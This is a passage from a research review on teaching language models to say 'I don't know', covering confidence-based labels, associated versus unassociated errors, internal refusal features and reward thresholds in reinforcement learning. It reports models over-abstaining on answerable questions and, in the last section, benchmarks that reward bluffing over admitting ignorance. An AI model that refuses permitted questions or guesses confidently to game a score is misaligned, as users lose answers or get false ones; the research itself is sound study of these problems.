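With $K = 2/3$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, this is 47%, so the model would decline nearly half the questions in a group where it knows nine answers out of ten. With the natural mix it would decline 10%. CRaFT uses the same lopsided mix, but it doesn't select examples at random, so the formula describes it less well.

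Other attempts face the same tradeoff. Recall Rewrite had the highest abstention recall but the lowest precision of the methods Becker and colleagues compared. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also notes that abstention training tends to produce either too many abstentions or too many made-up answers, and aims to avoid both by building its labels from the model's internal beliefs.

### The model's own doubt as the label

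Testing a model against correct answers requires having the correct answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the model's confidence in its own answer instead. If the model gives its answer $y$ to a question $x$ the overall probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the answer is $m$ tokens long, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{m}$$

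Dividing by $m$ keeps long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long.

They ranked 700 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA by this score. They then trained the model to respond "I'm not sure" to the lowest-scoring questions and to give its own answer, right or wrong, to the others. For comparison, they trained other copies to abstain on exactly the questions the model had got wrong. The test used another 700 questions about entirely different people and things.

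| Model | Answers that were wrong: untrained | Correctness labels | Own confidence | Share answered with own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

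Asaria and colleagues adjusted the confidence threshold so that models answered about the same share of questions after either kind of training, and they detected no difference between the methods in any of the six models. This doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 test questions, so the margin of error on its 28.6% is roughly 12 points either way. Each figure also comes from a single training run. One apparently large effect in an earlier round with 250 questions disappeared in the larger test.

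Still, the comparison is encouraging for anyone without an answer key. In a control, training the model harder on the doubtful questions instead of teaching it to abstain didn't reduce the share of wrong answers, so extra training alone can't explain the benefit. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) also found that labels based on the model's uncertainty matched or beat labels based on correct answers. Its uncertainty measure groups sampled answers by meaning, whereas the entropy version of R-Tuning groups them by wording, according to *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025). R-Tuning would therefore treat "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different answers.

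Over-abstention remained severe. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 56 right and 44 wrong answers per 100 questions when it answered every one. After training on its own confidence, it gave 32 right and 6 wrong, so it avoided 38 wrong answers but lost 24 right ones.

Asaria and colleagues also report that 36% of all items had answers that were wrong but too confident for the method to flag. This figure can't describe the settings in the table, where the models answered only 2% to 7% of all questions wrongly, so it presumably refers to a threshold at which they answered far more questions. A stricter threshold stops many of these errors, but it also stops many right answers given with similar confidence. The training can entrench the errors that get through, because it trains the model on its own confident answers without anyone checking them.

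### How many matched examples are enough?

About 1,000 examples can be enough to match the labels to a particular model. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had a model answer questions, graded its answers, and trained a small add-on module to predict which ones were right. The module doesn't change how the model answers. They tried between 200 and 20,000 graded answers and found that 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000, although performance kept improving slightly with more.

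The confidence estimates carried over to subjects that barely appeared in training. They also carried over from open questions to multiple choice, though transfer from multiple choice to open questions was harder. The models gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions, even though the training data contained none. The probability that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) averaged only about 72% over six models, where random scores would give 50%.

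Kapoor and colleagues tested what the module had learned by replacing the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options while keeping the original grades, which left only the question as a useful clue. A module trained on this data did surprisingly well but clearly worse than the original, so the original had learned partly which questions are hard and partly whether an answer fits the question.

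However, Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 itself did, so these predictions didn't depend on self-knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 learned to abstain nearly as well from Mistral's labels as from its own.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, made 1,000 labels more effective by first training on how consistently the model answered questions. They collected about 560,000 questions and had the model give its most probable answer and 20 sampled answers to each. The share of sampled answers that agreed with the most probable one measured the model's confidence, and an add-on module learned to predict this share from the question alone. They then adjusted the module with the 1,000 questions whose answers they had checked.

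| Training for Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC, familiar collections | AUROC, new collections |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only, no correctness labels | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| 560,000 correctness labels only | 86.2% | 85.8% |

The method needs fewer labels but still takes a lot of computing, since the first stage used nearly 12 million generated answers. But sampling two answers per question instead of 20 worked just as well.

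These results also show that a model's own uncertainty isn't always enough to predict which answers are right. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts, agreement alone had an AUROC of only 55%, while the combined method reached 82% with the 1,000 labels. On ParaRel, the labels raised the AUROC from 62% to 84%. Some of the gain may come from recognising types of question that the model tends to get wrong, since Seo and colleagues reached 83% on ParaRel with a classifier that read only the questions. Asaria and colleagues tested neither collection, so their finding of no difference may not apply to such questions.

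The smallest training set comes from work on repairing a model. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, which made it worse at declining questions with false premises. Training on "I don't know" examples restored much of this ability within 60 updates. A simple classifier that could separate false from true premises using the original model's internal state also worked on the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuning had apparently damaged how the model responds while leaving its ability to tell the questions apart intact.

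They then repaired the model without retraining it. Using 128 honesty examples and 128 trivia examples, they found the neurons that mattered for declining but not for trivia, reset the ones that fine-tuning had changed most, and adjusted them to fit the rest of the network. On average over five tests, the damaged model declined unanswerable questions 31 points more often than answerable ones, and the repaired model 43 points more often. Training on 5,000 "I don't know" examples raised this difference only to 33 points, because the model declined more questions of both kinds.

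The choice of neurons may matter less than the method's name suggests. When Shi and colleagues chose them at random, the gap was still 36 points, so nearly half the improvement came from restoring any part of the network to its earlier state. This repair also needs an earlier version of the model that already declines to answer, which a base model can't provide. Most of the tests use questions that nobody could answer, so they show little about whether a model recognises its own ignorance.

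| Study | Training examples | What the model learns | Results on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,575 (ParaRel) | Adding "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | Average precision of 69–77% on new topics, against 93–94% on familiar ones |
| *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* | 10,000 (TriviaQA) | Saying "I don't know" | On Natural Questions, 0.4 (Llama 3) and 6.5 (Llama 2) points above random abstention |
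| Asaria and colleagues | 700, without correctness labels | Saying "I'm not sure" | New people and things only, from the same collections |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 1,000, nearly as good as 20,000 | Estimating confidence separately | Similar results on new subjects; some loss on new formats |
| Ni and colleagues | 1,000, after 560,000 without correctness labels | Estimating confidence separately | AUROC of 84% on both new and familiar collections |
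| Shi and colleagues | 256 | Recovering a lost ability to decline | Gap of 43 points on five tests, up from 31 |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, but the two methods that estimate confidence separately have the best evidence of transfer. They also handle over-abstention differently, because the developer can choose when to abstain after training. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above

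$$p^\star = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, $c = 0$ and the model should always answer. If a false medical answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%. Training on a fixed set of "I don't know" labels sets one threshold for every use. But a threshold only works well if the probabilities are accurate, and Kapoor and colleagues' estimates were still off by about 11 percentage points on average.

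### When the model's knowledge changes

Matched labels describe one model at one time. *KARL* (2026) objects that developers have to test every new model extensively to produce them, and that the resulting models decline to answer too often and transfer poorly to new domains. The objection about testing is weaker, because labels from one model can serve another of similar size, and 1,000 graded answers aren't many. Poor transfer is harder to dismiss, given the results on Natural Questions.

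The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared teaching models to refuse harmful requests before and after teaching them to admit ignorance. The models gave substantially fewer correct answers and lost general ability when the safety training came first, but not when it came second.

Many chatbots also search for documents before answering, which changes what they can answer from one question to the next. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that models given only irrelevant documents often declined questions they could answer without any documents. R-Tuning made this worse. The problem was reduced by a method that put both helpful and irrelevant documents into the training prompts and used "I don't know" as the training response only if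 neither the model nor the documents contained the answer. They also found that better-placed abstentions didn't always come with better calibration or more right answers overall.

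## Why are confident errors hard to train away with such examples?

Correct "I don't know" labels help only if the model can detect, on a new question, that it is about to make the same kind of error. With confident errors, it often can't. Asaria and colleagues, for example, reported that 36% of items were wrong but too confident for their label-free method to flag. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues looked for the cause in the internals of two open models and sorted errors by how the models produce them.

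### Portland and Chicago

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". If it holds no information about her, it may continue with "Portland", a plausible American city that has nothing to do with Johnston. This is an *unassociated* error. If the sentence is about Barack Obama, the model may continue with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears near "Chicago" in a great many texts, and the model draws on that link. This is an *associated* error. The same link gives the right answer when the question is where he taught law. (The researchers slip in the same way themselves, giving "Chicago" as the correct answer to where Obama studied. He taught there but studied elsewhere.)

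To sort real errors, they relied on earlier research into how models recall facts. The early layers gather information about a person at the tokens of the name. Attention heads in the middle layers carry it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Cutting the middle step reveals how much an answer depended on the name. The researchers therefore

1. had each model complete 12,293 statements about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, built from Wikidata;
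2. marked every completion right or wrong;
3. ran the model again with attention to the name blocked;
4. measured how far the probabilities of the next token had moved.

If $P$ holds the probabilities from the normal run and $Q$ those from the blocked run, the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

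The shift is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the two runs share no possible tokens. An error counted as associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% for Mistral 7B.

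This cut-off is strict. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so "unassociated" also covers errors that are partly based on the name. The test statements contain no cities, so Portland and Chicago are only illustrations.

### An associated error looks like a right answer from inside

The two groups of errors are defined by the effect of blocking attention, so that effect can't also be evidence that they differ, but other measurements also separate them. Cheang and colleagues found that corrupting the model's internal state at the name disturbed correct answers and associated errors much more than unassociated errors. In the upper layers, the internal states behind unassociated errors were similar no matter who the statement was about, while those behind correct answers and associated errors varied from person to person. On a scale of how cleanly two groups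 separate, where 0 means they overlap and 1 means they are far apart, unassociated errors and correct answers in Llama scored 0.40, while associated errors and correct answers scored 0.00.

The researchers then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal used to detect errors (Llama 3 8B) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
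|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The last row best shows why these errors are called "confident". Its score of 0.49 means that associated errors had about the same probability as true answers, so no probability threshold could have removed the errors and kept the true answers. Asking the model five times and checking whether the answers agreed worked slightly better on associated errors, at 0.62, compared with 0.84 on unassociated errors.

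The model's internal state at the last token contained some information about associated errors. At a moderate threshold, a detector based on that state flagged 60% of these errors, but also 32% of the correct answers.

Associated errors are more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. The model needs a lot of training text about someone to form a strong wrong association. Even for the best-known people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

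### Training on each kind of error

For the training test, Cheang and colleagues took 1,000 unassociated errors and replaced each of the model's answers with one of ten phrases for declining. They added 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. After fine-tuning on this mixture, Llama declined 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it used to get right.

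So it declined associated errors about as often as correct answers. The measure $d'$, used earlier to separate a general readiness to abstain from the ability to abstain in the right places, gives

$$d'_{\text{unassociated}} = z(0.82) - z(0.295) \approx 1.45, \qquad d'_{\text{associated}} = z(0.28) - z(0.295) \approx -0.04$$

For associated errors, the training achieved nothing beyond making the model decline more in general.

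A second copy of Llama, trained instead on 1,000 associated errors, again with 1,000 correct answers, declined only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" helps to explain this. A model learns the average response to whatever group of questions it can recognise. Unassociated errors form such a group because the model's internal states for them are alike, but associated errors don't because each depends on its own subject. Inside the model, the nearest neighbours of "Obama, Chicago" include true facts about Obama whose answers the training is meant to preserve.

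Each test group had 200 questions, so the margin of error on most of these rates is about 6 points. The researchers trained only a small add-on module for a single pass, and a longer run might have raised the 33%. But more training could also lead the model to memorise the old associated errors without learning to recognise new ones.

The fine-tuned model also failed to use all the available information. With the same number of examples, the detector built on the last token caught 87% of unassociated errors while flagging only 7.5% of correct answers. Fine-tuning caught slightly fewer of these errors and lost four times as many correct answers. Some of the over-abstention that earlier sections describe may therefore come from how fine-tuning uses the model's internal signals, and could be avoidable.

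A rough calculation of what remains after such training applies the rates for the first copy of Llama to 100 questions about the most popular people. It assumes that the rates don't vary with popularity, which is doubtful.

| Per 100 questions about well-known people | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52 | 37 |
| Unassociated errors | 34 | 6 |
| Associated errors | 14 | 10 |
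| Declined | 0 | 47 |

When the model gives an answer, it is right 69% of the time, up from 52%. But associated errors, the ones neither the user nor the model can easily spot, rise from under a third of all false answers to more than 60%.

### Why a model keeps such associations

Associations like these are often useful. Wang and colleagues, whose models learned about invented people with telling surnames, give a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose that in one region of a space of inputs, 99% of the labels are $+1$ and 1% are $-1$. The best prediction there is the average label:

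$$f^*(x) = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

In another region the label is random, so the model can only memorise it case by case. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor with enough data approaches $\pm 0.98$ on new inputs in the first kind of region and 0 in the second. A detector that flags outputs with a strength below some threshold under 0.98 will therefore let through every prediction in the first region, including those about inputs the model has never seen. It would be easy to catch the errors of a model that only memorised its training data, but that model would have learned nothing general.

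Predictions in that region are right 99 times out of 100, so the theorem doesn't show that the confidence is misplaced. But as with any calibrated model, the confidence doesn't distinguish the one wrong prediction from the other 99.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in larger models, including GPT-5. For each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often over ten attempts. In two open models, most error detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap. Wikipedia overlap is only an indirect measure of what a model has learned, but the result suggests that associated errors aren't limited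 to small models.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I can't answer"

The training test used models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. Finished chatbots often decline questions about obscure people, and how they do this helps explain why they don't decline when the person is famous.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the Gemma 2 models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. To find features for recognising names, they asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they then compared how often it was active:

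$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on the unknown player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

These features affect what the model does. Adding the unknown-name feature to the internal state of the 2-billion-parameter chatbot made it decline nearly every question in a set of 100 about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The additions were about twice the size of the internal state, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

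Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before anyone had trained it to decline. This is some of the best evidence for Schulman's idea that a model already has the information it needs to hedge before fine-tuning. The finding also fits the results on unassociated errors. The unknown-name feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, and this same flow of information is weak when a model invents a birthplace for Brenda Johnston.

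Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to decline questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks something, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises that it has no record of him, because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features. When asked about Michael Jordan, the known-name features suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-name features during the question about Batkin makes the model pick a sport seemingly at random.

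This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-name features are weakly active, and suppressing them eventually brings back the refusal. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model responds that it can't name a paper with confidence.

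The Karpathy answer looks like an associated error because it makes a false statement about a well-known subject with a real link to the topic. It also suggests why typical "I don't know" examples do so little to prevent such errors. Most unanswerable questions in matched training data concern obscure people, because a model knows least about them. These examples strengthen the model's tendency to decline when a name is unfamiliar, but don't teach it what to do when it knows the name but not the requested fact.

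However, the account of Haiku is incomplete. Strengthening the model's "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### When the model has a warning sign and answers anyway

A model can also fail to decline a question even when its internal state contains a usable warning. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten chatbots with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying text left out necessary information.

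They looked at the moment before the model produces its first token. At that point every token has a raw score, or logit, which the model then converts into a probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". The *commit-abstain margin* compares the best of these with the best of all the other tokens:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

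A positive margin $\Delta$ means the model is about to answer. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, the top answering token is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the top abstaining one. One unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched the full response in 97.6% of cases.

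The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still above zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models therefore answered many of these questions despite the lower margin.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from every attention head and every MLP sublayer (the other main building block of these models):

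$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

where $v_k$ is the contribution of part $k$ and $\kappa$ collects what is left over. They gave a preselected set of these parts a dial between 0 and 1, and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. At the same time they pushed all the dials towards 1, and in a separate run towards 0. Parts whose dials resisted the push made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model.

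They conclude that some parts of the model build up a commitment to answer in the earlier layers, while others push towards abstention later and too weakly. The second claim is less secure than it sounds, because a part counts as "abstention-promoting" if its contribution to the margin is larger on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A part that pushes towards answering on both kinds of question can meet that definition. Switching off either group also mostly turned abstentions into answers, although one would expect switching off the two groups to have opposite effects.

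There is stronger evidence that the circuit contains useful information. A small network that used only the circuit's contributions to determine whether to answer beat the sign of the margin by 12.2 percentage points. A network that used the same number of parts from outside the circuit did no better than the margin.

| What decides whether to answer | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered | Right decisions |
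|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 32.0% | 29.6% | 69.2% |
| Small network reading the circuit | 12.7% | 24.5% | 81.4% |

These figures are for the held-out test questions. The 24.5% isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two figures in its row because half the questions are unanswerable. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, and the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer fell by only about 5 points. Part of the gain may also come from a better threshold, since the researchers tuned the network's threshold but fixed the margin's at zero. However, AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The network also made better decisions than the margin on two datasets it had not seen in training, by 6.9 points on average.

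A model with this problem needs a better connection between its existing signal of doubt and its response, not new facts. Supervised examples should be able to provide that connection. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit is not evidence that a model has such a signal when it says "Obama was born in Chicago".

### How well do these errors match the two original kinds?

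Unassociated errors fit pattern completion fairly well. The model spreads its probability over many names or dates and states one because the sentence needs one, but it learns to stop doing this after training on 1,000 examples. Associated errors resemble Schulman's second kind, confident errors, because the model gives them probabilities as high as those of true answers. The match is imperfect because confident errors depend on how confident the model is, while Cheang and colleagues define associated errors by how much the answer depends on the subject's name.

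In the Moses and the ark example, the answer "two" comes from "animals" and "ark", so blocking attention to "Moses" would probably leave it unchanged. The test would then classify the answer as an unassociated error even though it is strongly associated with those other words. Researchers also define confidence differently. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt, whereas others look at the probabilities.

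| Error | Worded without doubt? | High probability? | Depends on the subject's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1874" as the birth year of an obscure mayor, at 4% | Yes | No | Probably very little |
| "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, at 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Two" for the animals Moses took | Yes | Probably | Probably not on "Moses" |

These definitions can make results look contradictory. Kim and colleagues found that internal signals were better than a model's outputs at detecting confabulations. These are errors that no rewording corrected and that came with no expression of doubt. The poor scores for associated errors don't necessarily contradict this finding, because many confabulations are probably guesses about obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues would class such guesses as unassociated errors, which they also found easy to detect from internal signals.

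An associated error also doesn't imply that the model lacks the right answer. Llama may well produce "Honolulu" in response to a differently worded question about Obama, but Cheang and colleagues did not check for this. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* did check, in a different setting, by taking questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly and putting a harmless message in front of them, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%.

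The same confident errors recur too often to be random noise. With Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors under two different opening messages overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors. Chatbots also made these errors with more confidence than base models did. About a fifth of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those from its chatbot version had a probability of at least 0.9. Labels from a single test of the model's knowledge would miss these cases, because the model passes the test and fails later when the surrounding text changes.

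Whether examples can remove an error seems to depend on whether the model's internal state distinguishes it from a correct answer. Confidence alone doesn't determine this, since a model may confidently accept a false premise while its internal state distinguishes false premises from true ones, as Shi and colleagues found. Training on rebuttals can then work well. For most associated errors, the distinction is faint. A model can be taught that Obama was born in Honolulu, or given a document containing that fact, and Cheang and colleagues recommend outside checks of this kind. Training it to say "I don't know" about Obama's birthplace would mostly endanger its correct answers about him.

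## What does reinforcement learning add, and what can it undo?

Schulman expected reinforcement learning to teach models when to hedge, because it scores a model's own answers, including the wrong ones. The result depends on how the scoring rule ranks a wrong answer against "I don't know", and some common rules make a model hedge less than it did before.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one loses $b$ and abstaining earns $c$, which can be negative. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $pa - (1-p)b$ points from answering. That is more than $c$ when

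$$p > \frac{b + c}{a + b}$$

With one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, this becomes $b/(1+b)$, the threshold used earlier for the pub quiz and the medical question.

Kang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B with two versions of such a reward. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. One gave 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%. The other gave −3 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, so the model should always guess. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

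All the copies started from models that supervised training had already taught to abstain on 50% of the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the trivia questions. After reinforcement learning, they still did well on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the copies that lost nothing for abstaining abstained more often. The copies that lost three points for abstaining guessed more often instead, so their reward had largely undone what the supervised examples taught.

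The threshold formula also fits most of the results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026). Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small chatbots on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and the reward for abstaining varied.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen 3 4B abstained |
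|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Blind guessing is right 25% of the time, so a threshold of 25% gives a model no reason to abstain, and neither model did. Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training. A model that couldn't tell which questions it knew would do best to answer everything when the threshold is below 47% and nothing when it is above, and Granite did roughly that. Qwen seems to have been better at telling which questions it knew. With the highest reward for abstaining, 82% of its answers were right, up from 67.5% before training. The test had only about 100 questions, so smaller differences mean little.

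A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should abstain when its chance of being correct is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this treats all questions as equally difficult. It varies the reward for abstaining from +1, when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. This reward is still 0 when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold remains 50%, and only the strength of the incentive on either side increases.

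The formula holds only if the scorer accepts every right answer. If it rejects a share $e$ of them, an intended threshold $t$ becomes $t/(1-e)$. With $t = 75\%$ and $e = 20\%$, the model should answer only when it is 94% likely to be right. Such mistakes are common when a program compares answers with a fixed list. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 responses from an experiment scored this way and found that 40 of the responses marked wrong were right. They did not pick the 150 at random, so the overall error rate may be lower.

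### When the scorer doesn't know either

Long responses need a score for each statement. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for every true statement and −3 for every false one, so including a detail raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Checking every statement against outside sources throughout training was too slow and expensive, so they trained a reward model to predict the results.

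A reward model is also a language model with gaps in its knowledge, and its score for a statement it can't assess is a "blind guess". Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on checked responses from GPT-3.5, which had more knowledge than Llama. Many of the statements unfamiliar to the reward model were true, so it learned to give unfamiliar statements high scores. They trained another on checked responses from Llama itself, where the unfamiliar statements were mostly false, and it learned to score them low.

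| Training | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, scorer trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, scorer trained on Llama's responses | 64% | 80% |

The last version made at least as many true statements as the supervised one, so it didn't become more accurate just by writing less. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model supplied a town, character names and a cast. The model trained with the better scorer wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. Leaving out doubtful details is a useful way to hedge, but demonstrating it by hand takes a lot of work because the doubtful details differ from model to model.

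### A reward needs something to reinforce

The need for supervised examples that Goldberg described depends on how often a model already abstains. Many current methods sample a group of responses to each question and compare each response's score with those of the others. If a model abstains with probability $q$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains at least one abstention is

$$1 - (1 - q)^G$$

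Jha and colleagues tested Granite on competition mathematics, where it abstained only 0.03% of the time even when the prompt invited it to. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After reinforcement learning alone, the model never abstained. They first gave other copies supervised training in which 30% of the responses, chosen at random, were "I don't know". If a model abstains 30% of the time, 94% of groups contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning, these copies abstained on 39% of the problems.

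Jha and colleagues count this as a success because, compared with the original model, wrong answers fell by 28 points and right ones by only about 11. But the copy trained only with reinforcement learning got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong, while the copy given supervised training first got 35% right and 26% wrong. Adding the supervised stage therefore removed 31 right answers per 100 problems and only 8 wrong ones. Labelling by correctness, as in R-Tuning, did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect this was because too many of those labels, about 60%, were "I don't know".

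Raising the penalty for errors doesn't solve the problem of a model that never abstains. Terven and colleagues subtract a cost $\tau$ from the reward whenever the model answers, so a right answer earns $1 - \tau$ and a wrong one $-\tau$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all $G$ responses in a group are answers, the learning signal for response $i$ is

$$A_i = (y_i - \tau) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(y_j - \tau) = y_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_j$$

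The cost cancels out. However large it is, the model learns only to prefer right answers to wrong ones.

Conversely, a model may abstain too readily. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always earn the higher reward. *KARL* reports that, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, such groups dominate what a model learns about abstention early in training. The model can fall into an "abstention trap", where it stops trying to answer questions it might have learned to answer.

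Many chatbots already abstain often enough for a reward to work. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B, which initially declined 9.4% of unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 65.1%, and adding supervised training first raised it only slightly more, to 68.1%. The supervised stage mattered much more for the harder task of declining and correctly explaining what was missing from the question. The model did this for 8.5% of unanswerable questions without the supervised stage and 55.1% with it. Goldberg's argument still holds, but for a plain "I don't know", an instruction in the prompt may now serve the purpose he assigned to supervised examples.

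### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the threshold is 0, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Vempala set out the consequences with Adam Kalai and two other OpenAI researchers in a September 2025 paper also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Vempala and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing made-up facts. They argue that new hallucination tests won't help much while the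 main benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

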